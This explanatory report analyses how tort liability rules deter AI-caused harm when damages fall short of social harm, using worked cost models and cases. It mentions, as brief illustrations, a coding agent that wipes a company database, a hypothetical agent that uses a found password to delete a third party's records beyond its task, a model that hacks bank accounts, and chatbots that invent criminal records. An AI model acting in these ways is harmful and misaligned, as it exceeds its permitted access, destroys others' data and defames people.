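# Liability rules and deterrence when AI harms exceed compensable losses

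## How damages are meant to deter

Tort law lets a person who suffers certain kinds of injury sue whoever caused it and recover money. These wrongs, called torts, include battery, defamation, deceit and careless driving that injures someone, but normally not breach of contract. The victim, rather than the state, brings the case and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false. A victim who wins usually receives compensatory damages, which shift their legally recognised losses onto the defendant. Most suits settle before trial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, so a firm estimating the cost of a future lawsuit is mostly estimating the cost of a settlement.

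Economists treat damages as a way of preventing harm. A firm that expects to pay for the damage it does has a reason to do less damage, without an official telling it how. Social harm is all the welfare an activity costs anyone, and compensable loss is the part of that harm for which the law lets someone recover money. If compensable loss falls well short of social harm, the firm may pay too little and so have too little reason to be careful. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect this problem with advanced AI in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Some of the harms they consider, such as election interference, do not translate easily into personal injury or property damage, and others could cost more than a developer can pay.

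### A coding agent and a stranger's data

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs commands on a computer. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Suppose a programmer at a retailer tells a coding agent to clear out old test files. The agent finds a stored password for a supplier's server and deletes the supplier's order records along with the test files. The supplier never chose the tool and may never have heard of it.

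The firm behind the agent could have made this less likely, say by having the agent stop and ask before any deletion. That takes engineering time and makes the product slower. If the firm doesn't have to pay for the supplier's lost records, it keeps the saving and the supplier bears the loss. Economists call the supplier's loss an externality, meaning a cost that a decision puts on somebody outside it. Internalising the cost means making the decision-maker bear it.

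Bargaining could in principle serve the same purpose as damages. Ronald Coase, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued in 1960 that if people could negotiate without cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement whatever the legal rule. But a software firm cannot negotiate in advance with everyone whose server its agent might reach.

Market pressure protects customers better than it protects strangers. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses restaurants to explain why. If diners knew how likely each restaurant was to poison them, a restaurant with a dirty kitchen would lose business even without lawsuits. If they knew only the average risk across restaurants, no restaurant would gain business by cleaning its kitchen, because diners couldn't tell that it had. The retailer in the example is something like a diner, and probably a poorly informed one. The supplier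 is not a customer, so market pressure on its behalf is weak even when every buyer of coding agents is well informed.

### Who can affect the risk

The developer is the firm that trains the AI model. The deployer is the firm that uses it in a product or service, here the company selling the coding tool. The retailer's programmer is the user, and the supplier is a third party. One company can fill more than one of these roles, as many AI developers do by selling their own products.

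Each of them could have prevented the accident or reduced the harm. The developer decides how to train and test the model, which affects how readily it runs irreversible commands. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe lapses that a developer might commit at different stages, such as letting a computer worm escape during testing, releasing a model that hacks into bank accounts when a user has only asked it to make money, or shipping a system that a criminal can exploit because it lacks reasonable safeguards. The deployer decides which files and passwords the agent can reach and whether it works in an isolated copy of the system. The user picks the task and decides whether to read the agent's plan before approving it. Even the supplier could have kept backups and cancelled old passwords.

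An AI model doesn't pay damages, so the incentive has to work on people and firms. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) starts from the premise that AI systems are not fully autonomous and that the human parties along the chain still need reasons to reduce harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) focuses on developers, deployers and potential victims. It separates people who choose to rely on an AI agent from people who have no say, such as a patient whose doctor runs a scan through a diagnostic system or a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. Its deployers include the doctor and the driver, whom this report would call users. The full chain also includes firms that retrain other firms' models, providers of tools for agents, and cloud companies.

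How to divide damages among the responsible parties is an open question. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 law as dividing liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination suits. *Acting with AI* (2026) would instead consider whether the user or the system held planning authority over the task. The division affects deterrence as well as fairness. If a developer and a deployer each pay half of every loss regardless of how careful they were, each gains only half of what its own precautions save, unless they fix the problem by contract.

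### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) uses the standard examples of driving and blasting. A driver has a duty not to injure people by driving carelessly, while someone who blasts rock with dynamite has a duty not to injure people by blasting, and having taken every precaution is no defence.

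Negligence is the usual rule. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon.

The best-known test for reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 men working from a tug in New York harbour adjusted some mooring lines badly, and a row of barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of it had gone ashore some 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

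Judge Learned Hand first used his famous negligence formula to decide whether the barge's owner, the victim in the case, had been careless too. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Because barges were moving in and out all day in wartime traffic, Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore recovered the whole cost of the collision but only two thirds of the cost of the sinking.

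### The accident model

Economists turned this kind of reasoning into a model in the 1970s, beginning with Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard statement. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and H the social harm if the accident happens. More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. Society is best off when the firm picks the x that minimises

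x + p(x)H,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Call that level x*. At x* the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Some risk normally remains, because removing it would cost more than it is worth.

The figures in this coding agent example are made up. Losing the supplier's records causes $1 million of harm. The amounts below are per customer of the coding tool, per year.

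| Precautions | Spending on care, x | Chance of accident, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)H | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent asks before deleting | $2,000 | 0.4% | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Also works in an isolated copy | $4,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Also a person reviews every command | $6,000 | 0.05% | $500 | $6,500 |

The best level of care is $4,000. The table also shows why economists apply Hand's formula to each further precaution and stop when the next one fails. The full set of precautions costs $6,000 and prevents $9,500 of expected harm, so it passes the test as a package, but its last step costs $2,000 and prevents only $500.

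Now suppose the firm is strictly liable and pays damages D whenever there is an accident. It will choose x to minimise its own costs, which are

x + p(x)D.

If D equals H, this is the same expression as society's, so the firm chooses x* even if it doesn't care about the supplier. If D is smaller than H, the firm will generally spend too little. Equality is hard to achieve because victims must sue and be able to trace the harm to the firm, the law must count everything they and others have lost, and the firm must have the money to pay.

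A negligence rule also leads the firm to choose x*. Suppose the court sets the standard of due care at x*, $4,000 in the example, and D again equals H. A firm that spends more gains nothing, since it already escapes liability at x*. A firm that spends less must pay for accidents, so it bears x + p(x)H, which is at least x* + p(x*)H and therefore more than x* alone. At $2,000 of care the firm would expect to pay $6,000 in all, while at $4,000 it pays only the $4,000. The firm therefore meets the standard, and if the supplier's records vanish anyway, the supplier bears the loss.

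Under strict liability, a court has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to determine what care would have been best and what care the firm took, and the standard cannot include precautions the court cannot observe. This could exclude much of what an AI developer does, since a court can check whether an agent asked for confirmation before deleting files more easily than it can establish how seriously engineers took odd results in testing. Strict liability rewards both kinds of precaution, because either lowers the damages the firm can expect to pay. Mistakes by courts can also increase care under negligence, because a firm that is unsure how a judge will see its conduct may take more than due care as a margin of safety.

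### How much of the activity

Care level is how cautiously a firm does something, and activity level is how much of it the firm does. For a coding agent, the activity level might be the number of customers or the hours the agents run. Shavell's 1980 article showed that a negligence rule controls only the level of care, even with a perfect standard.

In his example, a taxi driver who always takes due care still hits a pedestrian now and then, but owes nothing under a negligence rule. Fares therefore leave out the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxis and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the harm, fares rise to cover the expected damages, and demand falls to the right level.

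The same happens with the coding agent. At the best level of care, each customer costs society $4,000 in precautions and $1,000 in remaining expected harm. The seller bears the full $5,000 under strict liability, but only the $4,000 under negligence. If a customer would get $4,500 of value from the agent, after the ordinary costs of supplying it, the sale goes ahead under negligence and leaves society $500 worse off each year.

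The size of this error depends on p(x*)H, the expected harm that remains after proper care. That harm is close to zero for a well-designed spreadsheet, but it could be the larger part of the problem for a technology that stays dangerous even with proper care. A negligence suit does not normally address it, because courts examine how a defendant carried out an activity and rarely whether the defendant did too much of it.

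Strict liability can similarly weaken the victim's incentives. A supplier that knows it will recover every loss in full has no financial reason to keep backups. The defence of contributory negligence addresses this, in its simplest form, by denying recovery to a victim who failed to take due care. Other rules reduce the award, as in the barge case. These defences can restore the victim's incentive to take care, but they don't correct its activity level. A supplier with proper backups may still connect more of its systems to outsiders than it would if it bore the risk itself. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' levels of care can lead both parties to choose the right levels of care and activity, because each would have to bear the full loss and damages only move the loss from one to the other.

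### Deterrence and compensation

Shavell mentions a way out of that difficulty in a footnote, which is to make the injurer pay the state for the harm and leave victims to bear their own losses. Both sides then face the full loss, so both take proper care. The scheme gives victims no compensation, but it still deters because deterrence depends on what the injurer pays rather than on what the victim receives. An award equal to the victim's loss both compensates and deters properly only if that loss is the whole of the social harm.

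Tort law is a strange way to compensate victims, as the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out in the nineteenth century. It pays only people whose injurer was at fault and can afford to pay, and deciding who qualifies is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance compensates people more cheaply. Holmes concluded that liability exists to hold people responsible for damage they cause and to deter them from creating dangers. Richard Posner, a later judge and a leading figure in law and economics, went further and argued that the plaintiff gets the money only as a reward for bringing the suit.

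Many legal philosophers think this misdescribes the law. On the theory of corrective justice, which Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman developed in different versions, tort law is about one person's duty to repair a wrong done to another. Its defenders accept that liability deters, but they argue that deterrence gives separate reasons for the defendant to pay and for the plaintiff to be paid, without explaining why this defendant owes this plaintiff. The objection seems strong against the economic theory as an account of what judges think they are doing. It is weaker against the theory as a way of judging how well the law prevents accidents, which is how the 2003 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends reading it. The disagreement still affects what counts as a defect in the law. Suppose the supplier's own customers lose a week's trade because the order records are gone. On some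 versions of corrective justice, the law is right to deny them a claim, since the agent damaged nothing that belonged to them. An economist would count any real loss to society in that week as part of H, and would want the firm to pay for it whether or not the money went to the customers.

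## Care when damages cover only part of the harm

If the supplier's customers cannot recover damages for their lost week of trade, the firm behind the coding agent pays for only part of the harm its agent caused. A firm's covered share is the amount it expects to pay for harm divided by the social harm it expects to cause. A firm that expects to cause $40 million of harm a year and to pay $10 million has a covered share of 25%.

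A firm can pay less than the harm it causes in three ways. The law may not let anyone recover for some losses. Victims who could recover may never sue, or may sue and fail to prove their case. And a firm that loses in court may be what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it doesn't have the money to pay.

Suppose an accident does $1,000 million of harm and the law allows recovery for 70% of it, or $700 million. Victims successfully sue for 60% of that, or $420 million, counting settlements at the settled amount. The firm can pay 60% of what it then owes, or $252 million. Together, these shortfalls reduce the covered share to about a quarter of the harm, though none looks extreme on its own. Even if all three figures were 80%, the covered share would be only 51%.

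The multiplication works here because each percentage applies to the money left after the previous step. The result can be badly wrong if someone estimates the three percentages separately, because they are often correlated. Suppose the law recognises half of all harm, and victims sue successfully over that same half. Recognition and success both average 50%, which suggests a covered share of 25%, but the firm actually pays for 50% of the harm. Or suppose half of the harm consists of losses that the firm could pay for but that are too small to sue over, and the other half comes from a disaster that leads everybody to sue but leaves the firm with no money. Success in court and ability to pay each average 50%, which again suggests 25%, but the firm pays nothing.

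Large accidents also affect the covered share out of proportion to their number. Suppose nine accidents do $10 million of harm each and the firm pays for all of it, while a tenth does $910 million and the firm can pay only $100 million. The firm pays an average of 91% of the harm per accident, but its covered share is 19%, because it pays $190 million of the $1 billion in total harm.

### A strictly liable firm that pays a quarter

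Take a firm that spends x on care each year, and whose yearly chance of a serious accident is

p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x).

The amounts from here on are in millions of dollars, and the numbers are invented. With no care the chance of an accident is 10%. The first million halves it to 5%, and each further million does less. An accident causes harm H of 1,000, so the total cost to society is

x + p(x)H = x + 100/(1 + x).

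Total social cost is lowest when spending one more million on care reduces expected harm by one million, so 100/(1 + x)² = 1. The best level of care is therefore 9 million. The chance of an accident is then 1%, expected harm is 10 million and total social cost is 19 million.

Suppose the firm is strictly liable but pays only 250 for each accident. Its own costs are x + 25/(1 + x), which are lowest when x is 4. The chance of an accident doubles to 2%. The firm spends 4 on care and 5 in expected payments, for a total of 9. Society's costs are 24, because the expected harm is 20 and care adds 4. By spending 5 less on care, the firm has increased the expected harm by 10.

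The same calculation for other covered shares gives these results:

| Covered share | Care | Chance of an accident | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 1% | 19 |
| 81% | 8 | 1.1% | 19.1 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 1.4% | 20.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 2% | 24 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.2% | 33.8 |
| 1% | 0 | 10% | 100 |

A small gap between damages and harm causes little loss to society. When damages cover 81% of the harm, the loss is about 0.1 million, because the firm skips only the last million of care, which was barely worth spending. This seems like a good reason not to create elaborate legal rules to close small gaps. The loss grows quickly once the covered share is low, and a firm that expects to pay 1% of the harm takes no care.

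How much partial damages reduce care depends on the available precautions. In the earlier coding agent example, precautions came in steps, and the best level of care cost $4,000 per customer. A strictly liable firm would still choose that level if damages covered at least about two thirds of the supplier's $1 million loss. When a firm has only a few fixed options, a moderate gap between damages and harm may not change its choice.

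### Why a negligent firm has more to lose

Suppose instead that the firm is liable only for negligence, and that the court sets due care at 9. If the firm spends 9, it owes nothing when accidents happen, so its total costs are 9. If it spends less, it has to pay 250 per accident, and the lowest total it can expect is also 9, with 4 spent on care and 5 on damages. The firm is therefore indifferent when damages are 250 and better off taking due care when they are higher. Damages of 250 are a quarter of the harm and would cut a strictly liable firm's care by more than half, but under negligence they are just enough to keep care at the best level.

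The difference comes from the accidents that happen despite due care. Raising care from 4 to 9 costs the firm an extra 5. Under strict liability, this reduces its expected payments only from 5 to 2.5, because it still pays for the accidents that remain, so the extra care isn't worth it. Under negligence, it reduces expected payments from 5 to nothing, because a firm that meets the standard owes no damages, even for accidents it could not have prevented at reasonable cost.

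In Shavell's general version of this result, a firm still takes due care for some range of damages below the full harm. The figure of a quarter is specific to this example. In the coding agent example, the seller complies with a $4,000 standard only if damages are at least half of the harm. If due care would eliminate the risk, negligence has no advantage over strict liability, because no accidents would remain for a careful firm to avoid paying for.

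Negligence also fails more suddenly. When damages fall from 250 to 240, the firm's care drops from 9 to about 3.9. A court could avoid some of this drop by demanding less care. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) shows that a lower standard can lead to more care when the injurer has limited assets. Suppose the firm can pay only 160. If the court demands care of 9, the firm ignores the standard and spends 3, and social cost is 28. If the court demands slightly less than 7, the firm complies, and social cost is about 19.5. But the court would have to know roughly how much the firm can pay before setting the standard.

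The threshold applies to the firm's expected payment for a lapse, which is the award multiplied by the chance that a court detects the lapse. If courts detect only half of all lapses, the award has to be at least 500 to have the same effect. The chance of detection could matter a lot for lapses in training and testing AI models.

### What courts count when they set due care

A court must count the full 1,000 of social harm to set due care at 9. If it counted only a compensable loss of 250, it would set due care at 4, and the firm would spend 4 and owe nothing. Shavell notes that firms meet a standard they expect to be too low. The firm would take the same care as under strict liability with damages of 250, but victims would receive nothing.

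This problem arises when the law does not recognise some losses. It need not arise when victims fail to sue or the firm cannot pay, because a court has no reason to lower the standard of care in either case. Negligence therefore handles a shortfall in damages better when victims fail to sue than when courts don't count some of the harm.

In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) thinks that the harms that determine due care normally match the harms that victims can recover for, and he calls this the alignment principle. In one of his examples, a precaution costing 7 would remove 10 of expected harm, but half of that harm is emotional and the victim cannot recover for it. A court that counts all the harm will find an injurer who skips the precaution negligent, because 7 is less than 10, while a court that counts only the recoverable half will not, because 7 is more than 5. Porat is unsure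 which approach courts would take. The choice does not affect deterrence in this example, because an injurer who expects to pay 5 in damages will not spend 7 to avoid them.

Courts sometimes seem to demand more care than the damages alone would justify. Porat points out that a driver who injures a poor pedestrian typically pays less than one who injures a rich pedestrian, because the victim loses less income. He found no decision that let drivers be less careful in poor neighbourhoods. Geistfeld (2011), replying to Porat in *The Principle of Misalignment*, gives the example of death. Most American states award nothing for the enjoyment of life that a dead victim has lost, but courts still count the risk of killing someone when they decide how careful the defendant should have been.

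Geistfeld also describes a large exception for emotional or economic harm that comes without physical injury. Courts usually limit or deny any duty to avoid such harm, and harm outside the duty does not count when they decide how much care is reasonable. So low damages may do little to weaken a firm's care when the danger is a fatal accident, but if its system causes only distress or lost business, the standard of care may leave out most of the harm.

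Economic models of AI liability can exclude this problem by assumption. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, model a manufacturer of robots that can run either autonomously or under human control. They assume that courts award full compensation and set due care at the socially best level, and they find that the manufacturer and the users then take the right amount of care under either strict liability or negligence. In their introduction, they acknowledge that the law on autonomous vehicles can leave nobody liable in practice, because a known design limitation may not be enough to put the manufacturer at fault and the human operator may be unable to understand what the machine is doing in time.

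### Harm that the lapse did not cause

The one-quarter threshold also depends on the assumption that a careless firm must pay for every accident, even those that proper care would not have prevented. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, challenged this assumption. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, retells Kahan's example of a sports ground whose fence should be 10 feet high but is only 9. If a ball flies over at nine and a half feet and hurts someone, the missing foot of fence caused the injury. If the ball flies over at 15 feet, a proper fence would not have stopped it. The owner should pay only for the first injury, and Ben-Shahar says that this is also the common law rule.

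In the worked example, a firm that spends 4 has an accident 2% of the time, and half of those accidents would have happened even with care of 9. If it pays 250 only for the extra accidents, its expected payments are 2.5 and its total costs are 6.5. That is well below the 9 it would cost to comply, so it no longer complies. The general formula for its costs below the standard is

x + [p(x) − p(9)]D,

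where D is the amount it pays for each accident that its lapse caused. The term p(9)D does not depend on x, so subtracting it has no effect on which x is cheapest. The firm therefore chooses exactly the level of care it would choose under strict liability. If D equals the full harm, this is 9, and the limit on damages does no damage to incentives. If D is lower, care is too low, even for small gaps.

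Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reach the same conclusion in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* for any shortfall that reduces all payments in the same proportion. The textbook claim that negligence preserves incentives for care better than strict liability when damages are low depends on assuming that a firm that falls even slightly short of the standard becomes liable for all the harm.

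It isn't obvious which model describes real courts better. Courts normally require proof that the lapse caused the harm, but often nobody can tell whether it did. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014), in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, consider negligence that raises the chance of an injury from 40% to 50%. If an injury occurs, the chance that the negligence caused it is only 20%. A court that required causation to be more likely than not would always dismiss the case, and the injurer would have no reason to take care. They argue that courts often award full damages instead, once the plaintiff has shown that the negligence increased the risk. In *Evers v. Dollinger* (1984), one of the cases they cite, New Jersey's Supreme Court let a jury decide whether a doctor's negligence, by increasing the risk, had been a substantial factor in the patient's injury.

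How courts handle this uncertainty can matter more than the size of the award. In the worked example, a firm that spends 4 has doubled the risk, so there is a 50% chance that its lapse caused any given accident. A strict more-likely-than-not test requires more than 50%, so the firm pays nothing and will spend only 4, even if the award for a proven case is the full 1,000. If courts award full damages despite the uncertainty, the firm spends 9 as long as it expects to pay at least 250.

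Stremitzer and Tabbach prefer a compromise in which the firm pays after every accident, but only in proportion to the chance that its negligence caused it. A firm that spent 4 would owe 500 each time. For a firm that can pay in full, this gives the same incentive on average as Kahan's rule. A firm with only 250 loses everything in each accident, just as it would if it owed 1,000, so the one-quarter threshold still applies.

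AI cases are likely to raise this issue often. Li and colleagues point out that many firms contribute to an AI system and that its decisions can be opaque, so it is hard to tell whose conduct caused an accident. Herbosch thinks this closely resembles medical malpractice, where doctors cannot always tell whether different treatment would have saved the patient, and he expects that courts can use similar solutions. Negligence could keep developers careful even with fairly low damages if courts followed the more generous malpractice decisions, but probably not if they required clear proof that a particular lapse caused a particular failure.

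### Payments at the margin

The covered share is an average, but a firm deciding whether to spend another dollar on care needs to know how much that dollar will reduce its payments. These two measures often differ. They match in the strict liability example because the firm pays a quarter of the harm in every accident, so it saves a quarter of any harm it prevents.

Suppose the firm's activity also causes 30 of harm a year that no available precaution would reduce and that nobody can recover damages for. The firm still pays in full for accidents that care can prevent. If it spends 9 on care, it expects to cause 40 of harm and pay 10. It pays for 25% of the harm, the same share as before, but it takes the right amount of care because it would have to pay for any harm it could have prevented. Ben-Shahar illustrates the principle with *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918). The defendant had taken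 poor precautions against floods, but proper ones would have failed too because the flood was so severe. Excluding harm from such floods from damages doesn't weaken the incentive to prepare for smaller ones.

A company can also have a high covered share but a weak incentive to take care. Many victims of the drug DES could not show which company had made the product that injured them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the court made each manufacturer liable for a fraction of every victim's loss, equal to its share of the market. Suppose a company has 40% of the market and its product causes 40 of the 100 units of total harm. It pays 40, so its covered share is 100%. If it made its own product harmless, total harm would fall to 60, and it would pay 40% of that, or 24. It would prevent 40 units of harm but save only 16. Its competitors would save the other 24, which is why some of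 the economists Ben-Shahar discusses expect firms to take too little care under this rule.

A firm's incentive to take care also depends on whether the shortfall is a percentage or a ceiling. Suppose a precaution would reduce the harm from an accident from 1,000 to 500. A firm that always pays a quarter of the harm would pay 125 instead of 250, so it has some reason to adopt the precaution. A firm whose payments stop at 250, because of a statutory cap or because it has no more assets, would pay 250 either way and save nothing by adopting it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that percentages and ceilings have the same effect only when care changes nothing except the probability of an accident and does not use up money that would otherwise be available for damages.

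When the law compensates only some kinds of harm, it can distort the kind of care a firm takes as well as the amount. Suppose a firm pays in full for deleted data and nothing for distress, and the two harms are equally large. Its covered share is 50%, but it has no reason to prevent distress, so it will spend its safety budget on preventing deletions. A firm may also find it cheaper to hide its involvement than to prevent harm. For example, an AI company could keep few records of what its agents do, which would make claims harder to prove without making accidents less likely. Shavell uses the example of a company that dumps toxic waste at night to argue for damages above the harm when injurers can escape detection.

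### Too much activity even with proper care

The one-quarter threshold applies only to care. Like the careful taxi driver, a firm that meets a negligence standard of 9 ignores the remaining harm when it decides how much to sell. Raising the award from 250 to 1,000 would not change this, because a firm that takes due care pays no damages.

Under strict liability, larger damages would help control the amount of the activity. Suppose the firm's product is worth 12 to customers, after other costs. If the firm pays 250 per accident, its own costs are 9 and it sells the product, although the product costs society 24. If it paid the full 1,000, its costs would rise to 19 and it would drop the product. Negligence can control care better when damages are low, but raising damages under negligence would not control the amount of the activity.

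*Efficiency Fairness and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* also criticizes the Hand formula for its effect on how firms choose between methods. A firm can often do the same thing in several ways, some riskier to outsiders than others. If it can avoid liability by taking cost-effective precautions within whichever method it picks, it has too little reason to pick a safer one. For example, a company might be choosing between a coding agent that can reach any server and one that works only on local files. If courts ask only whether the company ran the more powerful agent carefully, the company will not consider the extra risk that remains even with careful use.

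### Unpaid victims and careless firms

If a negligence rule worked perfectly, every firm would take due care, so courts would never find anyone liable and no victim would receive damages, as Shavell points out. In the worked example, the firm takes exactly the right amount of care, but there is still a 1% chance each year of an accident that does 1,000 of harm. The victims bear all of that harm, so the firm's covered share is zero. A large number of uncompensated victims is therefore not enough to show that firms are careless, although it may be a good reason to provide insurance or public support.

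Some undercompensation may even be useful. Shavell notes that the best level of damages may be well below the harm if victims can change how much they expose themselves to a risk. For example, a supplier that bears part of the loss has a reason to connect fewer of its systems to other people's agents.

A scheme can also compensate every victim and leave the firm with no reason to be careful. Suppose the firm must pay 100 a year into a compensation fund, however safe it is, and the fund pays all victims in full. The firm gains nothing from care, so it takes none. The chance of an accident is then 10% and expected harm is 100, equal to the firm's payment. The covered share is 100%, but social cost is 100 instead of 19. A liability insurer that charged careful and careless firms the same premium could have a similar effect.

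A single lawsuit also gives a poor view of the firm's incentives because the judge sees only the victims who sued. Suppose a coding agent destroys records at four suppliers, costing each $1 million, and only one supplier traces the loss to the agent and wins in court. That supplier recovers its full loss, but the firm pays for only a quarter of the total harm. If this is typical, a strictly liable firm will choose its precautions as if the harm were a quarter of its actual size.

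## Expressive and dignitary harms

Deleted order records have a replacement cost, even if the firm behind the coding agent never pays it, but some harms have no such cost. A chatbot might insult an ethnic group, an image generator might make a sexual picture of a real woman, or a search assistant might invent a criminal record for a job applicant. These are different kinds of loss, and the law treats them differently, though people often call them all "expressive" or "dignitary" harms.

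### Insults, indignities and false accusations

The term "expressive harm" comes from American constitutional law. Pildes and Niemi (1993) used it in *Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights* to explain *Shaw v. Reno*, a Supreme Court decision about a majority-black congressional district in North Carolina. The district was 160 miles long and often no wider than a highway. No racial group could show that it had lost voting power, and white voters were still a majority in ten of the state's twelve districts. Pildes and Niemi concluded that the Court objected to what the map expressed about race, regardless of its effect on anyone's vote.

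Anderson and Pildes (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, apply the idea to individuals as well as governments. They say a person suffers expressive harm when someone treats her according to principles that express a negative or inappropriate attitude toward her. Their example is neighbours who casually throw beer bottles onto someone's lawn. The litter and the chore of clearing it up are ordinary harms, and the expressive harm is the neighbours' disregard for the owner. If the wind had blown the bottles there from the neighbours' bin, the litter would be the same, but there would be no expressive harm.

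Expressive harm in the strict sense depends on how someone treats a person, and it can occur even if nobody feels hurt. A dignitary injury wrongs an identified person, for example by attacking her reputation or using her likeness in a way she would not agree to. Speech can also cause material harm, as when a false accusation leads to someone losing a job.

Suppose a chatbot produces demeaning claims about an ethnic group. The output can express contempt even if nobody at the company feels it, just as, Anderson and Pildes point out, a musician can play sad music without being sad. But expressive harm also requires that somebody treat the group badly, most obviously the company. If the company fixed similar outputs about other groups but not this one because few of its customers belong to the group, its choice expresses disregard. If the output was a rare failure that the company had worked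 hard to prevent, it is closer to an accident that expresses no attitude. Members of the group who read the output may be equally upset in both cases.

Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a colleague and never shows it to anyone. This is a dignitary injury to her, and also an expressive harm, because he treats her as something for his use. She loses no money, and if she never finds out, she suffers no distress.

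A fabricated criminal record can do all three kinds of harm. The material harm is often the largest, because employers and customers act on what they read. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Wolf River Electric lost customers after they saw a false statement about it online. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026), conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products invented a 2001 assault conviction and a guilty plea over shooting a man in the leg. Google doesn't contend that these statements are true. He also alleges that he had already complained to Google about its AI. If a company knows that its product keeps accusing someone of crimes and does nothing, its conduct looks much like the neighbours' disregard.

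### Whether these harms reduce welfare

The argument for including expressive and dignitary harms in H, the social harm that damages should match, assumes that they reduce people's welfare, that someone can estimate by how much, and that the firm can affect how often they happen. If all three are true, an economist has no reason to treat an insult differently from a deleted file.

Lost jobs and distress clearly reduce welfare, but it is less clear whether the affront itself does, apart from anything people lose or feel. Shavell and Kaplow (2000), in *Principles of Fairness Versus Human Welfare*, argue that legal policies should be judged only by their effects on individuals' well-being, with no separate weight for fairness. On that view, an insult that affects nobody's well-being adds nothing to H. But they accept in *Fairness Versus Welfare* that people may have a taste for fairness, and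 that satisfying it is part of their well-being. Their approach can therefore count the anger of the people insulted and even outsiders' disapproval.

It is harder to say whether the undiscovered deepfake reduces the colleague's welfare. This one picture does not if welfare consists only of experiences, but it does if welfare includes getting what one wants, because she wants nobody to make such pictures. Even on the narrower view, a tool that makes such pictures freely available can reduce welfare, because people who know about the tool may worry about who is using it on them.

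Counting offence as a harm is awkward because people also take offence at true statements. If a chatbot's accurate account of a massacre upsets readers who would rather deny it, their distress is as real as anyone else's. A welfarist could reply that the account does more good than harm, but then the case for accurate history depends on how many people it upsets and how badly.

Anderson and Pildes argue that nobody can add expressive and material harms on one scale and then minimise the total. In their view, people should first rule out actions that express the wrong attitudes, and then consider the consequences of the actions that remain. A company that demeans a group and pays the correct price for it would still have acted wrongly. They see compensation as a way of recognising the wrong, including the token sums that courts award for some violations of constitutional rights. A token payment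 of one dollar won't deter a software company.

The deterrence argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Coleman (2003) notes in *The Grounds of Welfare* that most law and economics scholars want efficiency to be one consideration in law reform, whereas Kaplow and Shavell allow no others. Someone who rejects Kaplow and Shavell's view can still include the distress and the lost jobs in H and treat the affront as a separate reason to forbid the conduct.

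### Putting a price on the loss

Economists can estimate losses that have no market price by asking people what they would pay to avoid them, a method called contingent valuation. Its best-known use followed the 1989 wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, which released 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The state of Alaska paid for a survey to find out how much Americans valued a coast that most of them would never visit. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992), in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*, asked a national sample of households what they would pay to prevent another such spill, and estimated a national total of about $3 billion, or a little over $30 per household. That is about 750 times the direct loss from missed recreation in Prince William Sound, which the economists Hausman, Leonard and McFadden put at about $4 million.

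In *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (1996), Carson, Hanemann and colleagues describe the argument over such surveys as highly charged. Federal rules for recovering damages from hazardous waste accept the method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, but critics argue that including values of this kind can make damages arbitrary. Respondents don't have to pay what they offer, and many have never thought about the question. They may also name a large sum just to show they disapprove of oil companies.

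That last problem seems worse for insults than for oil. Someone who says she would pay $50 to stop a chatbot from demeaning her neighbours may be expressing solidarity with them rather than stating a price. Small errors also matter. The United States now has about 130 million households, so each extra dollar in the average answer adds about $130 million to H. A poor group would also offer less than a rich one to avoid the same insult, because it has less money. Researchers could instead ask people how much they would accept to put up with the insult, but some would refuse to name a sum. Economists tend to regard such a refusal as a failure of the survey, while Anderson and Pildes would probably consider it a reasonable answer.

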